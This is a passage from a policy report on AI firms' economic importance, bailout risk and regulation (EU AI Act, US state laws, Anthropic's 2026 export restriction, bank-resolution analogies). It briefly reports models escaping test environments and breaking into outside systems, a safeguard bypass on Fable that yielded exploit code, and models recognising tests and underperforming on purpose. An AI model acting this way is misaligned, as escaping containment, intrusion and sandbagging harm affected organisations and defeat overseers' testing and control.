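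| Leases that haven't started | Almost $1 trillion | Future rent, largely for data centres |

These sums overstate what anyone could lose, much as the notional value of derivatives does. A company that has agreed to buy electricity for ten years loses money only if it can't use or resell the power.

Developers' orders support this debt. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's processors. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, and a cloud company may borrow to build a data center for the processors. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer, and the cloud company is left with an empty data center. A developer with modest revenue can therefore endanger much larger companies. Horowitz reports in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that the International Monetary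 Fund found 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt, and depended on $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

It is less clear how badly the banks would suffer. The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, their financing vehicles and electricity suppliers. That includes loans to utilities that would still have customers if AI companies stopped buying power. Euro area banks had committed only €24.3 billion to large companies in the AI supply chain, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. The ECB considers those banks well prepared and worries more about investment funds and private credit, meaning loans from funds and other non-bank lenders. Safeguards for both are less developed, according to The Brussels Times'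 *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

### Everyday use and defence

Service interruptions measure dependence on a single supplier better than user counts do. One occurred in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable because of national security concerns, and the models went offline. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that the company was still negotiating their return in late June.

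Officials probably wouldn't do the same to a power grid. They were much more worried about Fedwire, the Federal Reserve system that banks use to send each other money, because banks had warned that advanced models could leave it vulnerable. Fedwire carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and private alternatives couldn't handle all its transactions. Businesses may depend more on particular models as they use them for more work, so a later interruption may do more harm than the one in June.

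The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is harder to interpret. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The politician Tom Steyer recounts in *It's Time for Big Tech to Stop Kissing Trump's Ring* that the company stood to lose a $200 million defence contract, and that the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred it from government business. The government evidently wanted the technology enough to fight over the terms, but thought it could manage without Anthropic.

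The contract was worth a little over 1 percent of what Anthropic earned in the first half of the year. Like HSBC in 2008, the company had enough other income to refuse.

### Officials who already reason from dependence

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in a newspaper interview that the government might provide a "federal backstop" for the company's financing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon withdrew the idea, as *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, describes. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

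Later that month Sacks cited a newspaper's estimate that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth, and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. The two statements are consistent, since a country can do without one developer and still suffer if the whole industry stops building. But the second is a much broader argument for regulatory restraint, because it applies to any rule that might slow investment. It also depends on the newspaper's estimate, and someone would need to check whether that estimate subtracts imports.

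Central bankers have since raised the question more cautiously. In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked, "is this industry becoming another too big to fail?" (CNA's *Fed's Schmid says finances around AI buildout merit watching*). The next month he asked the same about an AI "ecosystem" of linked firms and contracts (CNA's *Need to understand if AI "ecosystem" getting too big to fail*), which is probably the better question because the debts are connected. Schmid called for closer study and didn't propose a rescue or looser rules.

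In a Wall Street Journal article that November, Senator Adam Schiff argued that no AI company is too big to fail and that Congress should rule out a taxpayer rescue, and he planned a resolution to that effect. House Democrats had already introduced one in October, and a draft quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* would also refuse failing companies "exceptional regulatory support". This would cover help that involves no spending, such as relaxing a rule. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer) calls such help a covert bailout, but uses the term broadly enough to cover ordinary deregulation of healthy firms.

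The House resolution isn't binding, and the one Schiff planned would only declare a position. Members of Congress who vote for them today could still vote for a rescue during a crash, when refusing would look much more damaging. In the 1980s the FDIC also hoped to make large depositors bear losses, but it backed down when Continental Illinois was about to fail.

Economic importance has also made officials more willing to oversee AI. After the banks warned about payment systems, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent moved the administration away from a hands-off approach and helped shape a voluntary review process for advanced models.

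### Why a firm gains from seeming too big to fail

Leicht, writing a few weeks after Friar's remark, doubted that OpenAI was planning for a rescue, since a rescued company might never win back investors' trust. He thought OpenAI gained more from the impression that a rescue would come. AI developers need favourable decisions on matters such as copyright, electricity and building permits, and politicians find it harder to withdraw that support if they fear a stock market crash. The impression also reassures lenders and partners who might hesitate over a risky data-centre deal.

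This is structural power, although OpenAI can deliberately increase it through large deals, each of which gives another company or government a reason to want OpenAI to survive. Friar's remark did damage because it made public an unspoken assumption, which the White House then had to reject.

Leicht also gave three reasons why a rescue might not come:

1. **Governments rescue firms for their political importance, not their market value.** Carmakers had many workers in Michigan, an important state in elections, when Washington rescued them in 2008 and 2009. OpenAI has few employees, mostly in California. It could claim strategic importance, as Lockheed did in 1971, but a crash would itself make people doubt that AI was so valuable.
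2. **Other firms could reuse much of what a failed developer left behind.** Many of the planned data centres didn't exist yet, and new owners could find other uses for the finished ones. A car factory is much harder to convert.
3. **AI companies are unpopular.** A politician who rescued one would have to defend the decision to voters who already distrusted it.

The second reason looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Companies have since borrowed heavily to build, and the ECB warns that many of the debts will outlast the useful life of the chips they paid for. Buildings may be easier to rent out again than five-year-old processors. The first reason applies better to developers than to their lenders. If a developer's failure threatened banks or pension funds, the government could protect the creditors but not the shareholders, as it did at Continental.

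The price of insuring a company's debt roughly indicates whether investors expect the government to rescue the company. In November 2026, insuring $100 of debt from CoreWeave, a cloud company that Nvidia has invested in, cost about $13 a year. Investors who were sure of a rescue wouldn't pay that much, so they evidently doubted that the government would protect CoreWeave's creditors. They may be more confident about a larger company.

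### Would an expected rescue make developers less careful?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers accidents, such as an AI system disabling critical infrastructure. He uses *charity hazard* to mean a firm's loss of caution when it expects the government to bear some of its losses.

Imagine that a developer faces a 3 percent chance of causing a $100 billion accident, and that $1 billion of extra testing would cut the chance to 1 percent. If the developer would have to pay for the whole accident, the testing is worthwhile:

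expected saving = (3% − 1%) × $100 billion = $2 billion

If it expects to pay only the first $20 billion, it saves 2% × $20 billion = $0.4 billion and loses money on the testing. Society would still gain $1 billion on average.

Trout sets two conditions for charity hazard in frontier AI. Possible accidents must be large enough to force an emergency response, and the government must consider the industry too important to let fail. He thinks the first condition already holds and the second is becoming more likely. Besides rescuing a firm with cash, the government might pay for the emergency response and care for the victims, or give the firm cheap loans and contracts afterwards. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible relied on government emergency services, although the government seems to have recovered most of its costs.

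He also argues that a rescue and a regulatory backlash partly exclude each other, so a firm that expects harsh new rules after an accident has less reason to count on help. But American banks got both help and stricter oversight after 2008, as did TEPCO after Fukushima. Executives could reasonably expect the rescue first and the stricter rules later.

Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and he favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic accidents. His argument is theoretical, and he doesn't measure whether any developer has cut back on safety because it expects government help. A developer's owners would also lose heavily if a rescue wiped out their shares, so the effect of expected help on safety depends on whom the government would protect.

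### How AI firms compare with banks, power companies and telephone networks

| Industry | Can customers replace one supplier? | How fast does trouble spread? | Local jobs | Can the firm move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Deposits move easily, loans less so | Days, in a run | Branches and head offices in many districts | Sometimes, at a cost |
| Power companies | Rarely at short notice | Minutes, in a blackout | Plants and repair crews | Hardly at all |
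| Telephone networks | More easily where mobile and cable compete | Minutes for an outage, months for a bankruptcy | Engineers and call centres | Hardly at all |
| Frontier developers | Often | A day for shares, probably months for debts | Few, and concentrated | Staff more easily than computing capacity |
| Cloud companies and chipmakers | With difficulty, because capacity is scarce | A day for shares, probably months for debts | Many during construction, fewer afterwards | New projects can, finished data centres can't |

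Frontier AI firms differ from banks most in how quickly they can fail. Anthropic's shareholders can't withdraw their money as a bank's depositors can. They can only sell their shares to someone else at a lower price, and the company's models keep working in the meantime. The Fed's stability report compares the data-centre boom with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Telephone service continued then even as the companies providing it went bankrupt, so the precedent is more encouraging for users than for investors.

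Customers can also often switch models. A company that has built its software around one model has to test the replacement, but that is much easier than finding another electricity grid. Switching helps less if the problem lies with a chipmaker or cloud company that several developers share, and it is possible only if competitors survive. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first.

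The jobs that frontier AI developers provide give them little of the local influence that regional banks had over members of Congress in 2018. Data centres could change this, since companies were planning or building more than 3,000 across the United States in early 2026. But their owners are mostly cloud companies, and a legislator who wants a data centre in her district needn't oppose safety tests for models.

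It is harder to judge how easily AI developers could relocate. Leicht warns that AI progress would slow or move abroad without government support, and a developer can move researchers more easily than a power company can move a plant. But a developer that moved would still need chips and data centres, and the export controls on Mythos and Fable show how much control the US government has over American models.

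AI firms' share prices may be more sensitive to regulation than those of the older industries. A power company's value comes largely from its existing customers, whereas AI share prices, according to the ECB, depend on very ambitious expectations of future earnings. A rule that only delayed a new model could therefore lower share prices on the day the rule was announced, even if no one lost a service they were using.

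## What has happened to AI rules so far

In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules on AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices, but it kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models and began enforcing them on August 2. Governments that mainly wanted to protect the value of frontier AI firms would be expected to do almost the reverse and relax the duties on the most capable models first.

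### What the European Union postponed

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Much of it concerns *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or guides a medical device. Their makers must control risks, document how each system works and show that it meets the law's requirements. Developers of general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT have separate duties.

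| Part of the Act | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and biometrics | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
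| Power to fine the developers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the old date for regulated products. The amending law came into force on July 27, six days before the main deadline, according to Cooley (2026). Its preamble, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were all late, and that keeping the original date could have made compliance much more expensive.

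The standards were late, and a company can't easily show that its hiring software meets an unfinished standard, so some delay seems reasonable. But governments had caused part of the problem by setting up their own authorities late.

Lobbying and worries about growth probably affected the timing. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission publicly refused. Mario Draghi, who had written an influential report on Europe's weak growth, then called for a pause in the high-risk rules, and in November the Commission proposed a delay. The bodies writing the standards had already warned in the spring that they would be late, so new evidence doesn't fully explain why the Commission changed its mind.

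The change also weakened the Act by exempting more high-risk systems from its rules. A company that has sold a system before the rules start can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting them. A hiring tool launched in October 2027 would have had to comply from its first day under the old date, but now its maker can keep selling it to private employers without complying for as long as the design stays essentially the same. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for most products, but it gives companies a reason to launch early and change little.

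Other amendments narrowed the Act openly. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that only assist users or improve efficiency. They also exempted AI in machinery from most of the Act and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. Much of this relief goes to manufacturers and software companies across Europe. Frontier developers got little, so if economic importance influenced these amendments, it was probably that of the manufacturers and software companies.

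The same law made some rules stricter. It banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026. It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for more of the systems that developers build on their own models.

### Enforcing the duties on general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's duties on new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 despite heavy criticism from parts of the industry (Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*). Developers of older models have until 2027 to comply. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control (European Commission's *Commission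 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $33 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion.

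The first serious use of these powers may concern accidents during testing. In July OpenAI revealed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, after a testing partner mistakenly gave it real internet access. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

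Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing anonymous sources, that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it is studying the replies, and it hasn't fined either company.

The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts some research done before a model goes on sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. That reading seems sensible, though a court might disagree. If the Commission drops the matter, outsiders will need to know whether it did so for this legal reason or because it feared a dispute with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws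 to target American companies.

### California and New York

American states have passed frontier AI laws too, but weaker ones than legislators first wanted. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to change it.

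| | California bill, vetoed 2024 | California law, 2025 | New York bill as passed | New York law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
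| Bans releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |

Newsom objected in his veto that the bill covered models by their size and cost, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also gave economic reasons, pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warning against holding back innovation. OpenAI had threatened disinvestment in a letter that August, saying that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

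Newsom's objection to a size threshold was fair, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank had shown in banking. But it was a reason to cover more models, and SB 53 still selects models by training computation, then applies its main duties according to the developer's revenue. The objection therefore can't explain why SB 53 demands less than the bill he vetoed. A better explanation is that he asked a group of academics for advice after the veto, and they recommended starting with transparency. Their advice was new evidence of a sort, and it also favored the kind of law that companies disliked least.

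New York fits the lobbying explanation better. Hochul said she wanted a common standard with California, which would save companies from following two sets of rules. Matching California's existing law meant giving up the bill's ban on unsafe releases. A month before she signed, a political fund backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. Nobody has shown that this changed the text, and the amendments kept the 72-hour deadline.

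States have since added some outside checks. In Illinois, frontier developers will soon have to hire outside auditors under a new state law. California is about to start approving organisations that verify AI risks, and will oversee their work (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. The industry's economic importance was not enough to keep it in the bill. Many Republican governors wanted to keep their states' powers, and child safety campaigners had made the issue easy to understand.

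President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose rules the administration considered too burdensome. He cited economic growth and American dominance in AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed the California and New York laws among developers' obligations on December 2, 2026.

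The latest attempt to override state AI rules came from Anthropic, which had earlier defended them. In June 2026 it urged Washington not to block state rules before federal standards existed, according to a headline in The American Bazaar (2026). It later shared a draft federal bill privately with members of Congress, and the draft leaked. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the bill would override state laws on disclosure, testing and incident reports, let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and allow the government to block a model only in extreme cases. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. The draft is consistent with the company's June position because it would create federal standards, but they would be weaker than critics had expected from Anthropic's public statements.

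### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic

The Trump administration has also restricted a frontier developer more abruptly than any of these laws would have. On June 2, 2026, the president ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. A week later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few cybersecurity partners. It also released Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public.

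On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

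The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. He said publicly that the work had strengthened "America's leadership in AI" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026).

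A discovery by Amazon researchers was fairly clearly the immediate cause. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

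Officials have given two reasons why this justified such a drastic order, and both may have mattered. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic for not taking the government's concerns seriously enough. A source close to the company replied that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

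The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government published neither the order nor its legal basis when the restriction began (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Some people suspected that officials were singling out Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to approved partners, which makes that explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out.

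Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that export controls normally apply to goods, software or technical information that crosses a border. A model such as Fable stays on its servers, and foreign customers only send it requests. Anthropic complied with the order, so no court has decided whether export law covers this kind of access.

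The June restriction is strong evidence that officials are willing to restrict an economically important AI company. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026), and the company said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. But Anthropic was still private at the time. It listed its shares in November, so a similar order now would probably cause losses for ordinary savers within minutes, and officials might hesitate more.

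It is harder to say why officials lifted the restriction so quickly. They did so after a technical fix and a set of promises, which is consistent with sound judgement, but they may also have worried about cutting businesses off from a leading American model. Whatever their motive, the decision fails the test of checkable evidence, because the government hasn't published the figures that would show how dangerous the original technique was or how much the fix helped.

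The episode also changed the voluntary system. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson used a similar method on the banks in 2008. It works quickly, but it depends on what officials want at the time. Gregory Meeks, the committee's leading Democrat, complained that the administration was making policy through private letters to individual companies.

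### Britain's postponed bill

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A year later, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that the government had yet to keep the promise. Ministers had postponed the bill, reportedly to stay close to the new Trump administration and to keep Britain attractive to AI companies. In the meantime, they published an action plan for AI and economic growth.

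Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets and America's direct influence over the industry. A developer that disliked a British rule could keep a model out of Britain and lose only a small part of its income. HSBC could refuse Britain's rescue in 2008 for much the same reason. A threat to disinvest is therefore more credible in Britain than in the EU or the United States.

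However, Britain has some influence that doesn't depend on market size. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the government's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release, though no law required Anthropic to allow it. This cooperation could be an argument for waiting to legislate, because the government learns about new models without driving companies away. But a company can withdraw voluntary access just when the results become embarrassing. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, which would give Britain a legal power without fixing technical details too early.

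Britain's case looks the most like structural power, but it is also the hardest to check. The government never published a strict draft, so there is no text to compare with a weaker one and no record of which firms asked for what.

### When developers ask for regulation

In 2026 several heads of AI companies called for more oversight. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed independent safety evaluators and more government power over dangerous releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator would be a mistake.

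Companies have a respectable reason to want common rules. An opinion article in The National notes that a developer that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of its caution, whereas a rule makes its rivals slow down too. Stigler would have suggested that established firms also want rules because they can afford requirements that keep newcomers out. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, similarly expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

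The details of a proposal help to show which reason matters more. FINRA enforces laws that Congress wrote, and the SEC supervises it. Better Markets, a campaign group quoted by Ramzanali and Lenhart, still doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately, and warns that an AI version without a public agency behind it would be even weaker. A developer that wants real restraint should accept supervision by a public agency and evaluators that it doesn't choose or pay. Anthropic's leaked draft did badly on the independence of evaluators. Even so, these companies are asking for some form of oversight, which bank executives seldom did when regulators proposed higher capital requirements in 2023.

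The public is also worried. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited. That October, thousands of people, including prominent AI scientists, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Strict rules normally have a better chance when the public is paying attention. This may explain why so many laws have passed during an investment boom, although voters who worry about AI in general don't necessarily follow arguments about reporting deadlines.

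### China and real uncertainty

Officials who soften AI rules often mention investment and China together. A senator who fears a fall in the stock market and one who fears Chinese military power may both vote to override state laws, and both will talk about American leadership. Rivalry with China can also justify stricter rules. The June restriction came amid fears that China and other rivals could misuse American models. Two weeks later, Lutnick cited American leadership as a reason to be pleased that Fable was coming back.

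Economic motives are easier to distinguish from the race with China when the two conflict. Nvidia earns more if it can sell advanced chips to China, but a government concerned only with the race would block those sales. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Economic motives seem to have mattered a good deal in that decision, but the evidence is ambiguous because supporters also argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

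Uncertainty about the technology is another honest reason to hold back on AI rules. Dickinson argues that legislators have to guess how AI will develop and may write rules that become outdated or lock in early designs. He prefers general laws against fraud and injury, which courts can apply to new cases. Those laws work reasonably well when a chatbot defames someone, but they offer much less protection against an accident too large for the company to pay for, since courts can award damages only afterwards.

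Dickinson also warns that when formal rules are too slow to change, agencies turn to informal pressure, which is less open to the public. The June letter fits that warning, although the problem there was that Congress had passed no law on releasing models.

Support for low-cost rules that produce information, such as incident reports and published safety plans, can help distinguish officials who are unsure what to require from those who are protecting investment. Unsure officials should welcome these rules because the information would help them decide later. Newsom passes this test because he vetoed the stricter bill but signed a law that requires both incident reports and published safety plans. The 2025 attempt to block state AI rules for ten years fails it because it would have stopped states from collecting this information and put no federal requirement in place.

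## Designing AI rules that can withstand economic pressure

California's frontier AI law requires developers to report serious incidents, but it sets no conditions under which officials must restrict a model. An official who receives an alarming report must still decide whether to act, perhaps while share prices are falling and thousands of businesses rely on the model. Legislators regulating older industries have tried several ways to make such decisions easier or to remove officials' discretion.

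### Making supervisors act early

In the savings and loan crisis, American supervisors let insolvent lenders stay open and keep growing. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires regulators to take set steps as a bank's capital falls, known as *prompt corrective action*. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, gives the thresholds then in force. Regulators used several ratios, and the simplest compares capital with total assets:

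| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What regulators do |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | Nothing extra |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Can restrict deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 4% | Make the bank carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 3% | Add tougher measures, which can include removing managers |
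| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a narrower definition of capital | Generally close the bank within 90 days |

The 2008 crisis was the law's first serious test. From the start of 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories. Of these, 270 failed, all at a loss to the deposit insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without reaching those categories, with a median loss of 29.1 percent. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO found that losses were only 1 to 3 percent of assets lower for banks that had gone through the early-action process, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

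The main problem was that capital falls late in a bank's decline. At the beginning of 2008, bad loans and repossessed property came to 4.5 percent of assets at banks that later failed, but only 1.25 percent at similar healthy banks. Supervisors had usually noticed the trouble. More than four fifths of the failed banks that GAO checked had been on a watch list, typically for 631 days. But in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or waited until the last days before failure. Two decades earlier, GAO's *Bank Supervision* had recommended tying mandatory steps to specific unsafe practices. The 1991 law allowed regulators to act on poor management or bad lending, but they seldom used that power.

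Regulators told GAO that the law had helped in other ways. State officials found it easier to close a bank when the law required it, even though they often faced heavy pressure to wait. The 90-day limit also gave buyers time to examine a failing bank, which led them to bid more. So the law seems to have worked against forbearance, but only after a bank had reached the trigger.

A trigger also fails if the regulator changes how it measures the danger. In 2017 the Swiss regulator, FINMA, gave Credit Suisse relief from its capital requirements. A parliamentary inquiry found that the relief hid the bank's true condition and prevented timely correction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Swiss Bank Watchdog Blundered on Credit Suisse, Report Finds* (2024). Without it, the bank would have fallen below its capital minimum in 2022, as *Swiss report fingers Finma on Credit Suisse capital ratio* notes.

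A frontier AI firm's revenue would be an even later signal of trouble than capital was for banks. Better triggers for regulatory action would be a serious incident, the theft of a model or a failed safety test. The first incident of a given kind could bring extra monitoring, the second could stop the developer from offering the affected feature to new customers, and the third could lead to suspension.

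A sensitive trigger catches more failing banks but also forces healthy ones into costly changes. Such false alarms would be a bigger problem for AI, because tests of AI models are much less reliable than banks' financial accounts. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Developers would also have a reason to choose easy tests if a failed test automatically led to suspension. It would be safer to make only the early steps automatic, let an official cancel later ones if they publish their reasons, and treat a skipped test as a failed one.

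### Duties that rise with size

Under the international standard, the surcharge on global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) runs from 1 to 3.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. It depends on a bank's size, complexity, foreign business and links to other firms, and on how hard the bank would be to replace. The American formula can produce a higher surcharge, and JPMorgan's rose to 4.5 percent at the start of 2024. The surcharge is meant to make a big bank safer and give it a reason to shrink.

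There is little sign that designating banks as global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) makes them shrink, since JPMorgan has kept growing. The evidence on safety is mixed. None of the eight American G-SIBs failed in 2023, but they also faced stricter supervision than the three regional banks that did, and Credit Suisse, which collapsed that year, was a G-SIB. Werbach and Zaring (2023), in *Systemically Important Technology*, point out that the designated banks came through the pandemic well, but that was a fairly easy test because governments were also supporting the banks' borrowers.

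Judging firms by size alone misses some dangerous ones. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), American officials protected uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank mainly because other banks had similar customers or funding, and less because of the failed banks' own size.

Regulators could require a large AI developer to undergo more independent testing and strengthen its protection against theft as more businesses come to depend on it. These duties would be more useful than a requirement to hold extra capital, because shareholders' money can't undo the release of a dangerous model the way it can absorb a bad loan.

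Publishing a list of systemically important developers could backfire, though. Investors might take it as a list of firms that the government would rescue, and lend to them at lower rates. Leicht argued that OpenAI already gains from seeming too big to fail. Developers would benefit from being listed unless the extra duties cost them more than they saved on borrowing.

### Plans for orderly failure

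Large American banks must write living wills that explain how they could go through bankruptcy without unusual government help. If a plan isn't credible and the bank doesn't fix it, regulators can demand more capital, restrict the bank's growth or eventually make it sell businesses. For the biggest international banks, regulators also prepare their own plans. FINMA's plan for Credit Suisse was a *bail-in*, which would have wiped out the shareholders and turned the bank's bonds into new shares.

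Credit Suisse came closer to testing such a plan than any other G-SIB. In October 2022, customers were withdrawing up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. FINMA spent the following months preparing a bail-in with American and British authorities, and on Saturday, March 18, 2023, it sent them near-final legal documents. The bail-in would have converted more than 50 billion francs of bonds into equity and raised core capital to about 44 percent of risk-weighted assets, roughly three times what UBS is expected to hold under Switzerland's planned rules. On Sunday the authorities arranged for UBS to buy the bank instead.

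Credit Suisse's shareholders received 3 billion francs in UBS shares, whereas a bail-in would have left them with nothing. The Swiss government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, a guarantee that UBS gave up in August 2023. An emergency decree also stopped both banks' shareholders from voting on the takeover.

Swiss officials feared that a bail-in would spread panic so soon after the American failures, and they doubted that customers would trust a rescued Credit Suisse. Extra capital wouldn't necessarily have stopped the withdrawals, because the bank still met its capital requirements that weekend and was failing for lack of cash. American law also made a bail-in difficult. Turning bonds into shares counts as a sale of securities, and staff at the SEC thought a bank would struggle to prepare the necessary disclosures in a weekend.

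The Financial Stability Board concludes that its framework is sound because the bail-in was ready to use, though it was judging its own standards. According to the Swiss Parliament's *Lessons from the Credit Suisse Crisis* (2024), the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, maintains that the takeover was better than the alternatives, and the inquiry credited the authorities with preventing a global crisis. These judgments may well be right, and having an alternative probably helped the authorities in the talks with UBS. Still, creditors of other large banks now have less reason to believe that officials will carry out a bail-in.

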